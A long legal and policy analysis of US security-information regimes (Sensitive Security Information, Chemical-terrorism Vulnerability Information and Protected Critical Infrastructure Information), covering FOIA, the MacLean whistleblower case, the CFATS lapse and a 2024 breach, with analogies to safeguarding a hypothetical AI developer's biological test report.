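### FOIA requests, old records and appeals

Section 114(r) applies "notwithstanding" FOIA, so TSA can use Exemption 3 to refuse a request for SSI. Congress enacted this protection before October 28, 2009, so it does not have to cite the Exemption 3 paragraph, though a new statute would have to. Section 114(r) does not allow TSA to withhold SSI from a congressional committee with authority to receive it.

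TSA applied the label haphazardly in its first years. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that TSA had no guidance on what qualified as SSI or who could decide, and no system for reviewing old designations. Congress responded the next year with section 525 of the Homeland Security spending law, printed in the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 5441, Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2007* (2006).

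Section 525 makes some SSI available on request after three years, unless the department gives a "rational reason" in writing for keeping it secret. The requester receives a copy of that decision. The rule does not release much, because it excludes information in a current security plan or directive, as well as current information of 12 other types.

Someone who thinks TSA has wrongly labeled a record generally has to challenge the decision within 60 days in a federal court of appeals, because Congress gave only those courts the power to overturn TSA orders. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, applied this restriction to a traveler named Khalid who had sued over the No Fly List. It held that the district court could not help him because removing a name from the list would set aside a TSA order. The case did not involve an SSI label, but the same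 restriction can force a FOIA requester to fight over one document in two courts.

### Access for people who sue

Section 525 also gave people in civil lawsuits a way to see SSI. Families of September 11 victims had sued airlines and the government over airport security that day, but their case moved slowly because TSA withheld much of the evidence, according to *New law will alter handling sensitive information* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2006).

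A party in federal district court must now show that it has a substantial need for the SSI and cannot get equivalent information elsewhere without undue hardship. The party or its lawyer then becomes a covered person, subject to a criminal history check and a terrorism check, and the judge issues an order controlling access. TSA can still block access by showing that access would present "a risk of harm to the nation". Either side can appeal immediately. Anyone who misuses the information faces a fine of up to $50,000 per violation.

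In the watchlist case *Khairullah v. McHenry*, the government wanted to move the lawsuit to another court and gave the judge a secret memorandum and declaration. In the memorandum, it also argued that at least one plaintiff had no right to sue. In January 2025, Judge Mastroianni (2025) ruled that the plaintiffs' lawyers had to see both documents to respond. They could not get the information otherwise, because the government does not normally tell people whether they are on the watchlist. He required the lawyers to pass the background checks and planned an order that would keep the documents from their clients.

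Mastroianni sided with the government on one point. The plaintiffs had argued that information must originate with TSA to be SSI, but he found no support for this in the statute or the rule.

This procedure protects secrets while letting a court hear both sides. But if the sample report were SSI, someone suing the developer over harm from its model might obtain the report through section 525. A fair trial may well require that, but the prospect could discourage developers from volunteering candid reports.

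### The 2009 screening manual

The worst known leak of SSI came from TSA itself. In March 2009, while seeking bids for private passenger screening at Montana airports, the agency posted its manual for screening passengers and bags on a federal contracting website, with the sensitive passages blacked out.

The redactions failed because TSA staff had drawn black rectangles over the passages but left the text in the file, so a reader could copy the hidden words and paste them into another document, according to Security Magazine's *TSA Security Breach*. Each page carried the standard SSI warning. TSA took the manual offline on December 6, after an employee reported the problem, according to Government Executive's *Inspector general faults TSA's internal controls* (2010).

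The hidden passages identified a dozen countries, including Cuba and Yemen, whose citizens always received extra screening. The manual also showed identification cards that criminals could copy. TSA replied that this version dated from May 2008, that it had since updated the procedures six times, and that current screening remained strong. But the department's inspector general, Richard Skinner, found that TSA's controls on releasing SSI were deficient.

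TSA's reply has some merit, because an agency can change a procedure after it leaks. But no such change could undo a leak of the transcripts in the sample report, so putting them in a separate file would be safer than blacking them out in the public copy.

### The air marshal and the text message

Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal in Las Vegas, leaked SSI on purpose. In July 2003 TSA briefed all its air marshals on a possible al Qaeda plot to hijack airliners. A few days later it sent MacLean a text message canceling every overnight mission from Las Vegas until early August. He thought this was dangerous, and illegal because federal law required marshals on high-risk flights. A supervisor told him TSA wanted to save money on hotels. He called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done.

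MacLean then told an MSNBC reporter about the planned cancellations. After the story appeared, several members of Congress criticized the plan, and TSA reversed it within 24 hours. The agency did not know who had leaked the plan until after September 2004, when MacLean appeared on television in disguise to criticize the marshals' dress code and colleagues recognized his voice. He admitted the earlier leak in the investigation that followed, and TSA fired him in April 2006 for disclosing SSI.

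TSA did not label the text message SSI when it sent the message. The House Oversight Committee wrote that the agency applied the label retroactively, three years after the leak. TSA maintained that the message had been SSI all along because the agency's 2003 rule covered air marshal "deployments or missions". A federal appeals court accepted this in 2008, and MacLean did not dispute it when his case reached the Supreme Court.

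TSA's position follows from a rule that protects information by type, but it leaves employees to judge for themselves whether an unmarked message is SSI. The agency can then settle the question years later, when it has a reason to punish them. Clear examples of what is covered and a quick way to get an answer would help.

### Why the regulation was not "law"

MacLean argued that the whistleblower statute protected him. That statute bars federal agencies from punishing employees for disclosing information they reasonably believe is evidence of lawbreaking or of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It does not protect disclosures that are "specifically prohibited by law", or disclosures of information that an executive order specifically requires to be kept secret for national defense or foreign affairs. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the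 government argued to the Supreme Court that both TSA's regulation and section 114(r) prohibited his disclosure "by law". The Court rejected both arguments by seven votes to two.

Chief Justice John Roberts first explained why the regulation did not count as "law". Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in the same section of the whistleblower statute, once in the sentence at issue. When it wrote only "law" in the exception, it presumably meant to leave regulations out. The other exception requires action by the president, so it would be odd if any agency could create an exception by itself. If regulations counted, an agency could also defeat the statute by issuing a regulation against whistleblowing. Courts often treat regulations as "law", and Roberts did not rule that out, but the wording of this statute showed that Congress meant something narrower.

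Section 114(r) is clearly law, since it is an act of Congress, but the Court held that it did not prohibit MacLean's disclosure. The statute tells TSA to write regulations prohibiting disclosures that the head of the agency decides would be harmful, which gives TSA real discretion. The government itself said that an employee could reveal that marshals would be absent from important flights, as long as the employee did not specify which ones. Congress had not made that distinction, so the prohibition came from TSA.

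The government pointed out that the Court had accepted a similarly broad aviation statute under Exemption 3 of FOIA in 1975. Roberts replied that FOIA concerns information that a statute *exempts* from disclosure, while the whistleblower exception concerns information that a law *prohibits* employees from disclosing. A statute can let an agency withhold a record without forbidding anyone to reveal it.

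Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy. She agreed that a regulation was not "law" here but thought that section 114(r) was enough, because it says that TSA "shall" issue the prohibition. In her view, Congress had decided to prohibit disclosure and left TSA to work out which information the prohibition covered. She also noted that Congress could easily avoid the ruling in future by adding the words "and such disclosures are prohibited" to a statute like this one.

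The government had warned that the ruling would leave secrets to the judgment of 60,000 TSA employees, most of whom would not know why the agency made a particular security decision. Roberts called such concerns legitimate but left them to Congress and the president. Congress could make the SSI rules override the whistleblower statute or exempt TSA from that statute, as it had exempted the FBI and the CIA, and the president could issue an order covering the same information. Congress has not changed the wording of section 114(r) that the Court relied on.

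The ruling left most of the SSI system intact. TSA can still refuse FOIA requests, fine companies for leaks and discipline employees whose leaks reveal no wrongdoing or danger. The whistleblower statute in the case protects federal employees and applicants, so an airline worker would need to rely on another law.

Suppose an agency holding AI biological findings protected the sample report only through a regulation, and an official gave the transcripts to a reporter because the agency was ignoring them. The more dangerous the transcripts were, the easier it would be for the official to show a reasonable belief that they revealed a danger to the public. The agency could not lawfully fire the official for breaking its regulation unless Congress had prohibited the disclosure in the statute itself or the president had issued a suitable order.

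Whether Congress *should* do so is harder to decide. MacLean first went to his supervisor and the inspector general's office, but only press coverage got the marshals back on the flights. A ban that left employees no effective way to report a danger could have kept the cancellations in place during a hijacking alert. But MacLean revealed a scheduling decision that TSA could reverse in a day, whereas the publication of a dangerous transcript could not be undone. A ban on publishing the transcripts would be easier to justify if officials could take them to someone outside the agency who had the power to act.

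### Misuse of the label in both directions

The House Oversight Committee began investigating TSA's use of SSI in 2011, after the department accused one of the committee's members, Representative Jason Chaffetz, of unlawfully releasing SSI. Chaffetz had published parts of a presentation on airport security breaches. The committee answered that the SSI rules do not apply to Congress. Its Republican chairman, Darrell Issa, and its senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, issued the resulting report together.

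They found that TSA had labeled some information SSI to avoid releasing it. In October 2009, news organizations requested under FOIA a video of Chaffetz going through an airport checkpoint. TSA's SSI Office, whose career staff specialize in these decisions, found no SSI in it. A senior security official objected, and TSA's chief counsel asked by email how quickly staff could "mask" the pat-down. TSA released the video with that part blurred.

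Andrew Colsky, who then ran the SSI Office, also told the committee that senior officials had applied "extreme pressure" to mark embarrassing documents about body scanners as SSI. His account was partly secondhand, and he was plainly frustrated with the agency. The evidence in the video case is stronger because it includes emails from the time.

TSA also released information that its specialists wanted to protect. Its press office told reporters that air marshals had been aboard particular flights. In May 2008 it posted body scanner images on the agency's blog, although the SSI Office had designated them SSI. When an agency lawyer noticed, the office's deputy director, Robert Metzler, replied that the images would probably stay up. TSA later withheld 2,000 scanner images from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group that had requested them under FOIA.

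TSA's leaders had reasons for some of these releases. Kip Hawley, then head of the agency, wrote that he had the authority to disclose the marshals' role in one incident and that doing so had security benefits. Metzler told the committee that leaders had decided to show some scanner images because the public was worried about the scanners. He did not dispute their power to make such decisions, but he complained that they often did not write them down, so his staff could not tell whether to protect similar images in training documents or conference slides.

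The problem Metzler complained about is the easier one to fix. An agency head sometimes has good reason to overrule a specialist, and a new system for AI findings would need someone with that power. But if officials don't record their reasons before a release, no one can tell whether the decision was carefully considered or just convenient, and the next decision may contradict it.

The committee credited TSA with significant improvements. The agency issued a single SSI handbook in 2012, trained all its employees, including press office staff, and set up an online system for reporting leaks. TSA had moved the SSI Office several times, most recently into the Federal Air Marshal Service, where it said the office's work fit best. Colsky said the move had left it a "throwaway office" with no access to decision makers. The committee concluded that political appointees could still bypass the office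 too easily and wanted it to have a more prominent place.

### The Kennedy airport audit

Giving career specialists more power would not have prevented the next dispute. In January 2015, the month of the *MacLean* decision, the department's inspector general, John Roth, published an audit of computer security at John F. Kennedy International Airport. TSA's SSI Office had required him to black out several passages. Roth objected that the passages described weaknesses common to many computer systems, and that his office had published similar information in earlier audits without complaint from TSA.

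Roth had appealed to the head of TSA, but the head of the SSI Office replied instead and upheld the office's own redactions. Although Roth had computer security experts on staff, the agency he was auditing had more say over the label. He published the audit with the passages blacked out, along with his objections, and said he feared that officials had used the label to conceal criticism. Congress could see the full version, but the public could not judge who was right.

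Congress addressed the problem again in December 2021 with a law that gave TSA 90 days to ensure that it applied the label consistently and with reasonable security justifications. TSA also had to set a schedule for reviewing its guidelines, track every challenge to a designation or redaction, and record its reasons when it changed position. These records should make inconsistent decisions easier to spot, but TSA still decides the challenges itself.

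## Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information

Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI) is information about how chemical plants and similar sites protect themselves against terrorists. The Department of Homeland Security introduced the label in 2007 as part of its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) program. The CVI rules did more than the SSI rules to keep a company's security documents out of lawsuits. But Congress put the protection in the program's own statute, so the protection expired with the program in July 2023.

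### What the program collected

About 45,000 US facilities made, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a facility that held more than a set amount of any of some 300 "chemicals of interest" had to fill in an online survey called a Top-Screen. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that came to run the program, used the answers to identify high-risk facilities, of which there were about 3,200 in 2023.

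Each high-risk facility had to send CISA a security vulnerability assessment, which identified the facility's weak points, and a site security plan, which explained how it would meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, cybersecurity and background checks. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years.

The CVI rule (*Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) covers nine types of information. They include the assessments and plans, the department's letters about them, inspection records, and the information facilities submit for screening. Under the ninth type, the Secretary of Homeland Security can add similar information developed for chemical facility security.

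Section 623 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2023) protects only information "developed under" the program. A chemical inventory that a plant keeps for its own purposes or files under an environmental law is therefore not CVI, even if a terrorist could use it.

Chemical facilities had to submit their vulnerability assessments, whereas the developer in the sample AI report volunteers its findings.

### Who had to protect it

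The CVI rule applies to everyone with a need to know and to anyone else who obtains information that they know, or should know, is CVI. A facility must therefore protect its own copies. As written, the rule also covers an outsider who receives a leaked plan, though the First Amendment would probably limit the department's power to fine a journalist for publishing one.

People who hold CVI have much the same duties as people who hold SSI, and they face the same kinds of penalties: fines, orders to retrieve what they released and, for federal employees, discipline.

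To read CVI, a person normally had to become a "CVI Authorized User" by taking CISA's training and submitting an application. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) estimates that the application takes half an hour and counts 11,444 applicants in 2020, 12,931 in 2021 and 14,252 in 2022. Authorized users still needed a reason to see each document. The department could also require a background check or a nondisclosure agreement, and could limit a document to named people.

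A facility could share its CVI with its own staff and board members, and with outside lawyers, accountants, consultants and trade association employees, as long as they were authorized users with a need to know. According to CISA's *Disclosing CVI within a Facility and Among Private Sector Entities*, the facility did not have to notify the agency, but CISA encouraged it to log each transfer.

Like the SSI rules, this system would suit the sample report's method section better than its transcripts. A short course teaches people how to handle a document but does little to show whether they are trustworthy.

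### State officials and first responders

State and local officials could receive CVI if they needed it for chemical security work that the department had approved, funded or recommended. The statute also required the Secretary to give local officials the information necessary to prepare first responders for an incident at a high-risk facility, but let the Secretary decide what was necessary.

Officials who received CVI could not release it under state or local law. Without a similar bar, a state health department that received the sample report from a federal agency might have to release it under the state's open-records law.

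The statute refers to officials with a need to know "and the necessary security clearances", whereas the rule requires only a need to know. A fire chief without a clearance could reasonably be unsure which standard applied.

### Enforcement cases and private lawsuits

The statute treats CVI "as if the information were classified information" in proceedings to enforce the program. This gives the government much more control over who sees the evidence, though CVI remains unclassified.

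If the department accuses a company of a violation, the department decides which CVI the company and its lawyers need to respond. If the case goes to court, the government can privately ask the judge for permission to black out CVI, replace it with a summary, or admit the facts that the CVI would tend to prove. The judge must agree if the substitute gives the defendant enough to prepare a defense. If the judge refuses, the government can appeal immediately.

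In lawsuits unrelated to enforcing the program, no one can obtain CVI unless the Secretary chooses to allow it. People injured in a plant explosion could not use the CVI rule to demand the plant's vulnerability assessment, however much they needed it. The SSI rules are more favorable to plaintiffs because section 525 lets a judge grant access to someone with a substantial need. An AI developer would probably prefer the CVI approach because a candid report would be less likely to reach people suing the developer, but those people might lose the best evidence of what the developer knew.

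The CVI rules did not stop the government from using a company's information against it. CISA could read a facility's plan, inspect the site, and order the facility to fix any mismatch between the two. Even so, industry representatives told GAO that they could discuss weaknesses candidly with their longtime CISA contacts without fearing sanctions. GAO interviewed only six companies and a few industry bodies. Their accounts suggest that trust in particular officials can partly make up for the lack of a use restriction, though that trust can disappear when the officials leave.

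### How the program lapsed

Congress had always given CFATS an expiration date, which it had extended several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program for another two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). An attempt to bring the bill up in the Senate failed on July 26, shortly before senators left for summer recess, and the program's authority ended the next day.

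Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky opposed the program, arguing in a floor speech that it burdened businesses, kept new competitors out and duplicated the work of other agencies. GAO had found in 2021 that six of eight other federal chemical programs had some requirements that overlapped with it. Paul's objections were to regulating chemical plants and had little to do with keeping their security plans secret. But the secrecy provision was in the same part of the law and expired with the rest of it.

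CISA stopped inspecting facilities and could no longer make them report their chemicals or follow their security plans. It also stopped checking workers and visitors against the terrorist watchlist. It had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the list.

Several attempts to restore the program have failed. In 2024 Representative Andrew Garbarino proposed an amendment to reserve $70 million to run it. Representative Laurel Lee tried to revive it through the annual defense bill, according to 3E, a company that tracks chemical regulation. *Review* (2024), a September post on the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News, described action by Congress as doubtful because Paul rarely changed his position or gave in to political pressure. In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security told GAO that it still lacked the legal authority to run CFATS, and GAO's report the next month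 described the program as discontinued.

### What still protects the old records

The CVI rule remains in the Code of Federal Regulations, but CISA describes the text as "inactive". A company that writes a new vulnerability assessment today cannot make it CVI.

CISA says it still protects the CVI it collected before the lapse. It checks that anyone requesting a record is an authorized user with a need to know, and it trains those who are not yet authorized. Applicants now email a form because the online application is closed.

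The legal authority CISA cites is a clause in section 652 of title 6, which sets out the duties of the agency's director. The clause requires the director to ensure that material the agency receives is "protected from unauthorized disclosure" and used only for official duties. The clause is a reasonable basis for controlling which officials see the records, but it is much weaker than section 623 in two ways.

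The first concerns FOIA. Section 623 exempted CVI from FOIA and cited the Exemption 3 paragraph, as newer secrecy statutes must. The section 652 clause dates from 2018 and does not mention FOIA. A requester could argue that a release under FOIA is an *authorized* disclosure, which the clause does not prevent.

The government could reply that section 623 still covers information collected while it was in force. It won a similar argument in 2003, when the D.C. Circuit let the Commerce Department withhold export license records even though the export control law that protected them had lapsed. But the president had kept the export rules going under a separate emergency law, which has not happened with CFATS. The government might also use Exemption 4 for confidential business information, or Exemption 7(F) if a court accepted that the records served law enforcement purposes. Each of these arguments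 is plausible, but a company that submitted a plan in 2015 was promised much more certain protection than they offer.

The second weakness concerns copies outside the government. The section 652 clause gives duties to CISA's director, not to chemical companies. CISA says it cannot enforce the CFATS regulations, which include the CVI rule. If an employee now leaked an old security plan from a plant's own files, CISA probably could not punish the leak, although the employer could still sue or fire the employee.

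Congress could have prevented most of this uncertainty by adding one sentence that kept the protection in force for information already collected. A law protecting AI biological findings would need a similar sentence if it had an expiration date, because a dangerous transcript would still be dangerous after the law expired.

The lapse has also made some of the old information less useful. When GAO asked for program data, such as inspection and enforcement figures, it found that CISA no longer kept this data in a readily accessible form or in a way that reasonably ensured its quality.

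### The January 2024 intrusion

Six months after the program ended, someone broke into the system that held its records. Facilities had submitted their surveys, assessments and plans through the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, a set of online applications. The intruder got in through an Ivanti Connect Secure appliance, a device for connecting remotely to a private network.

On January 19, 2024, CISA had issued an emergency directive ordering federal agencies to protect these devices against flaws that hackers were exploiting. The intrusion into CISA's own device began four days later.

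According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the intruder installed a webshell, a program for running commands remotely on a hacked machine, and used it several times over two days. CISA noticed suspicious activity on January 26, took the system offline and began an investigation.

The intruder may have had access to five kinds of data:

| Data | What it could reveal |
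|---|---|
| Top-Screen surveys | Which chemicals a facility held, how much, and how it stored them |
| Security vulnerability assessments | Weak points, and the location of security features |
| Site security plans | Alarms, barriers and cybersecurity controls |
| Terrorist vetting submissions | Names and birth dates, and sometimes passport numbers and aliases |
| User accounts | Names, job titles, business addresses and phone numbers |

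CISA found no evidence that the intruder copied any of this data or moved beyond the Ivanti device. The data was encrypted with AES-256, a strong standard method, and the intruder could not reach the keys with the type of access they had. These facts make a serious leak unlikely but do not rule one out, and they come from CISA's investigation of its own security failure.

CISA said in its notice that the number of people and organizations at risk met the threshold for a "major incident" under federal information security law, but it did not say how many people were affected. White House guidance sets that threshold at 100,000 people for personal data. The program had been vetting about 500,000 people when it ended, so the number affected could be several times that threshold.

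The intruders also reached a second system through the Ivanti flaws. In March 2024 CISA acknowledged that it had taken two systems offline but would not confirm which ones. An unnamed source told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that they were the chemical tool and the Infrastructure Protection Gateway. The Gateway holds assessments of critical infrastructure, including Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), which companies submit voluntarily under a separate law. CISA's later notice about the chemical tool does not discuss the Gateway, so companies that had volunteered information learned much less from it than chemical facilities did.

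CISA sent letters to the facilities on June 20, nearly five months after it discovered the intrusion. By then, plant managers could have been reading about the breach in the news for three months without knowing whether it involved their own security plans. If an attacker had obtained the plans, the facilities would have lost nearly five months when they could have moved cameras or changed procedures.

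Many of the workers and visitors whose data was at risk were even harder to reach. Their employers had submitted their names for vetting, and CISA had no authority to collect their addresses. In its letter, CISA (2024) asked facilities either to notify these people or to send their contact details to the agency. Both were voluntary, and CISA offered no payment. It also posted a public notice and offered 18 months of identity protection to anyone vetted between December 2015 and July 2023. CISA could not warn many of them directly because it had collected less personal data, a practice that is usually good for privacy.

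The CVI rules controlled what honest people did with the records, but they could not secure the computer system that held them. The system contained records going back to 2007, including those of facilities that no longer had to report. An agency that collected AI test reports in a similar online tool would create an attractive target, and one intrusion could expose every developer's unfixed weaknesses at once. It would be safer to keep the transcripts on an offline system, or to leave them with the developer and let officials read them there.

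### Reading rooms for accident scenarios

In 1999 Congress tried a more open approach to a different set of chemical records. The Clean Air Act requires facilities with large amounts of certain dangerous chemicals to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan. The plan estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in a worst-case accident and in a more likely one, and how many people live within that distance.

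The EPA had intended to post these plans online. The FBI and others warned that terrorists could use a searchable national collection of worst-case scenarios to choose targets. Congress responded with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenarios from FOIA and required the government to write rules for public access to them.

Under the rules that followed in 2000, anyone who shows identification can read paper copies of the scenarios in federal reading rooms. There must be at least 50 of these rooms around the country. Readers can take notes but cannot photocopy or remove the pages. They can look up ten facilities a month anywhere in the country, as well as those that could affect the area where they live or work. A facility can also publish its own scenario.

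The rules let residents learn about a nearby plant fairly easily but make it slow for anyone to compile a national list of targets. CVI offers the public no comparable access. The difference is partly justified, because a security plan shows how to get into a plant, while an accident scenario describes what an accident could do. But residents who want to know whether a plant is well protected have to rely on government inspectors, and there have been no CFATS inspections since 2023.

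In a report on chemical plants, the Congressional Research Service (2006) wrote that restricting information might be the cheapest way to reduce the risk of terrorism, but that it would also make it harder for the public to learn about dangers and hold facility owners accountable.

A reading room works best when the danger comes from collecting many records that each do little harm alone. It could therefore suit detailed test scores for many AI models, or descriptions of safeguard weaknesses that developers have mostly fixed. It would not suit the transcripts, because a reader could copy the most dangerous passage of a single transcript by hand.

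### Did secrecy hinder emergency planning?

A 2018 GAO audit found that first responders and emergency planners might lack information they needed to prevent deaths and injuries at high-risk facilities, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Other laws require facilities to report some of their chemicals to local planners, but more than 200 of the CFATS chemicals might fall outside those laws. For those chemicals, CFATS records could be the planners' only official source.

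CISA's predecessor had built a way to share the records through the same Infrastructure Protection Gateway that intruders later reached. But officials from 13 of the 15 local emergency planning committees that GAO selected said they had no access to CFATS data through it. Those 15 committees covered 373 high-risk facilities. The sample was small, and the finding does not cover whether anyone was hurt because planners lacked access.

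Section 623 required the Secretary to share what first responders needed, so the law was not the main obstacle. The CVI rules added work, though, because local officials had to complete training and apply before they could read any CVI. Even a short application may be too much for a small volunteer fire department, especially if no one has explained what the department would gain.

The worst chemical disaster of the program's lifetime occurred in April 2013, when a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate that killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders. The company had never reported its ammonium nitrate to the Department of Homeland Security, so the department had no CVI about it to share.

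That August, President Obama ordered agencies to share more information with local planners and first responders, and to look for ways to tell the public more about chemical risks without harming national security (order reproduced by CustomsMobile). In 2014, GAO compared federal and state records and found more facilities with ammonium nitrate than the 1,300 or so that had reported it to the department. Some did not have to report, and others may have failed to, according to congressional testimony by GAO's Anderson (2019). The department later compared its data with that of other agencies and states to find facilities missing from its own.

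This evidence suggests that secrecy made planning somewhat harder, but that incomplete records and poor distribution mattered more. Staff who know the facilities can help distribute information. One company told GAO that when an illegal campfire spread to its perimeter fence, its CISA contact quickly brought in the police, the fire department, a hazardous materials team and the railroad that owned the land next door. CISA's active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. Companies told GAO that they no longer know whom to call.

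## Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) is security information that the owners of power grids, water systems and other essential services volunteer to the Department of Homeland Security. Congress created the protection in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, part of the law that founded the department. Congress wanted the private companies that own much of this infrastructure to tell the government about weaknesses in it. In return, the Act limits what officials and litigants may do with the information.

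Unlike the SSI and CVI rules, the PCII rules bar regulators from using a submission against the company that made it. An AI developer deciding whether to volunteer a candid biological test report would probably care more about this protection than about any other rule.

### What qualifies

The Act defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), known as Part 29, sets out the detailed rule. It covers information not "customarily in the public domain" about attacks and threats, how well a system could resist them, and related operational problems and repairs. The rule explicitly mentions security testing, so red-team findings would fit if an AI model counted as critical infrastructure,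 which is uncertain.

### From submission to penalty

Suppose a water company hires engineers who find that an intruder could take control of its pumps through an old remote-access system. The company wants the government to know about the weakness, but does not want it made public in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

The company sends the engineers' assessment to the PCII Program Office at CISA, or to a federal employee elsewhere whom the program manager has chosen to receive submissions. It attaches an "express statement" that it is volunteering the information and expects protection under the Act. An authorized person also signs a statement that the information is not customarily public. A drafting error made the rule seem to require two express statements for an electronic submission until CISA corrected it in the Federal Register in December 2022.

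The assessment becomes PCII only if the company sends it to the right office. If it emails a copy to the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates drinking water, that copy is not PCII.

A submission is voluntary if Homeland Security did not use a legal power to compel it, even if the department could have done so. Information that a company sends to support an application for a security grant therefore qualifies. Information that the company previously gave the department in a regulatory proceeding or a licensing decision does not qualify.

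Protection begins when the assessment arrives. The office has 30 days to acknowledge it and assigns it a tracking number. The program manager then validates the assessment by checking that it meets the legal requirements, with no fixed deadline. If the office is inclined to reject the assessment, the company has 30 days to respond and can withdraw it at any time before the final decision. It can also say whether it wants a rejected document returned, destroyed or kept without protection. The manager can approve types of information in advance, and submissions of those types count as validated on receipt "without further review".

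The program office marks the validated assessment. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *PCII Protections from Disclosure* (2016), a document without the marking and an identification number is not PCII, whereas an unmarked document can still be SSI. Having one office do the marking should avoid many of the errors that auditors found at the Defense Department, where staff across the department mark their own documents. But officials who quote the assessment in their own reports must still remember to mark those reports.

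The protection has no end date. The office can remove it only if the company asks or if the information turns out to have been public when the company submitted it. This would be a drawback for the list of planned fixes in the sample AI report, because the government could not release the list without the developer's agreement, even after the developer had finished the fixes.

Only employees and contractors of federal, state, tribal or local governments may read the assessment. They need training, homeland security duties and a need to know, and those outside the federal government must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. CISA runs background checks where practicable. According to GAO's *Information Sharing* (2006), the program office kept a catalog that described each submission in terms general enough to share. Officials could use it to learn that an assessment existed and then ask to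 read it.

Other water companies cannot read the assessment. CISA can warn them about the remote-access system, but must not reveal any business secrets or which company reported the system. The same rule would be awkward for the method section of the sample report, because other AI developers would need enough detail to test their own models, and a warning with that detail might also reveal whose model had failed. The access rules suit the transcripts better, because a few government experts could read them but most people could not. An academic biologist would have to work as a government contractor to read them.

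A state agency that receives the assessment can share it with its contractors, under conditions, and with others whom the program has already authorized. For anyone else, the program manager must get the company's written consent. The company cannot veto which federal officials read it, and the government does not need consent to use PCII in a criminal investigation or to give it to Congress, GAO or the department's inspector general. A federal official who thought CISA was ignoring a serious danger could take the assessment to Congress, but would have to notify CISA in writing at the same time.

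A federal employee who knowingly leaks PCII faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both, and must lose their job. The SSI and CVI rules have no prison term. Congress put the ban on leaking PCII in the Act itself, so a leaker would probably find it harder to claim whistleblower protection than the air marshal Robert MacLean did.

These criminal penalties do not apply to contractors or state officials. GAO reported that a contractor who mishandled PCII mainly risked losing the contract, and that the program relied on agreements with states to prosecute violators under state law. The PCII rule also does not require the water company to guard its own copy, whereas the SSI and CVI rules would.

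### The four protections and their limits

| Protection | What it prevents | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| From FOIA | Federal agencies releasing the submission to a requester | Does not cover information an agency obtains in another way |
| From state and local disclosure laws | State and local agencies releasing a submission they received from the program | Does not cover a public body's own records, according to a California court |
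| From regulatory use | Agencies using the submission for other regulatory purposes | The company and the program manager can consent; regulators can gather the same facts themselves |
| From use in civil suits | Anyone using the submission directly as evidence or in pretrial discovery | The company can consent; does not cover criminal cases or certain securities filings |

The Act protects a submission but does not make the facts in it secret. GAO gave the example of a company that must report its emissions under the Clean Air Act. The company cannot meet that duty by sending the figures to the PCII program instead, and the environmental regulator can use the figures it receives as usual. Similarly, a state inspector who found the water company's faulty remote-access system on a routine visit could order the company to replace it.

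The inspector would have more trouble after reading the PCII assessment. Federal officials may not use PCII "directly or indirectly" for other regulatory purposes, and state officials may use it only to protect infrastructure or in criminal cases. The company could argue that the inspection improperly used its submission. A cautious regulator might not read PCII at all, and would then know less about the systems it oversees.

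Part 29 applies the limit on civil suits even to drafts and copies that the company keeps, including the opinions and conclusions in them. If the pumps failed and someone was hurt, the victim could not use the engineers' assessment in court, even if the copy came from the company's own files. The victim would need other evidence that the company knew of the weakness, such as maintenance records.

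Courts might not accept this part of the rule. The company wrote the assessment before it contacted the government, and a victim could argue that demanding the assessment from the company counts as obtaining it independently. The department said in 2016 that no court had overturned the Act's protections, but the few state courts that had discussed them had treated them as a secondary issue.

### Why few companies took part

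GAO reviewed the program about two years after it opened. By January 2006 it had received 289 submissions, most of them from owners of infrastructure such as power plants, banks and food businesses. The program office had validated 266 and rejected 14. It was still reviewing 8, and the submitter had withdrawn 1. The office had also trained about 750 people to handle PCII, mostly at Homeland Security.

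Some of this information was useful. Officials in the department's cybersecurity division told GAO that one submission had been important to an investigation and that the owners would not have provided it without the Act's protections. The Federal Emergency Management Agency learned that a state had useful information about dam security but would not share it without protection. The state submitted it as PCII, and the agency used it to develop general advice presented at a workshop. But the department had not used PCII to issue any alerts. The National Security Agency, which had also used PCII once, said the information had not changed the conclusions of its investigation.

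GAO found several reasons why companies held back:

- The department had not explained what information it needed or how it would use it.
- Companies could not control which federal officials saw their submissions.
- They had to submit directly to Homeland Security, although many had closer relationships with other agencies.
- No court had tested the protections, and the department had repeatedly missed its own deadlines for a final rule.
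- They could easily see the risks of sharing but saw little benefit in return.

The lack of benefit seems to have mattered as much as the legal risk. Companies wanted better threat analysis and help assessing their weaknesses, but the department was focused on immediate threats. Its intelligence office did not consider PCII essential because its analysts studied potential attackers, and PCII was mostly about weaknesses.

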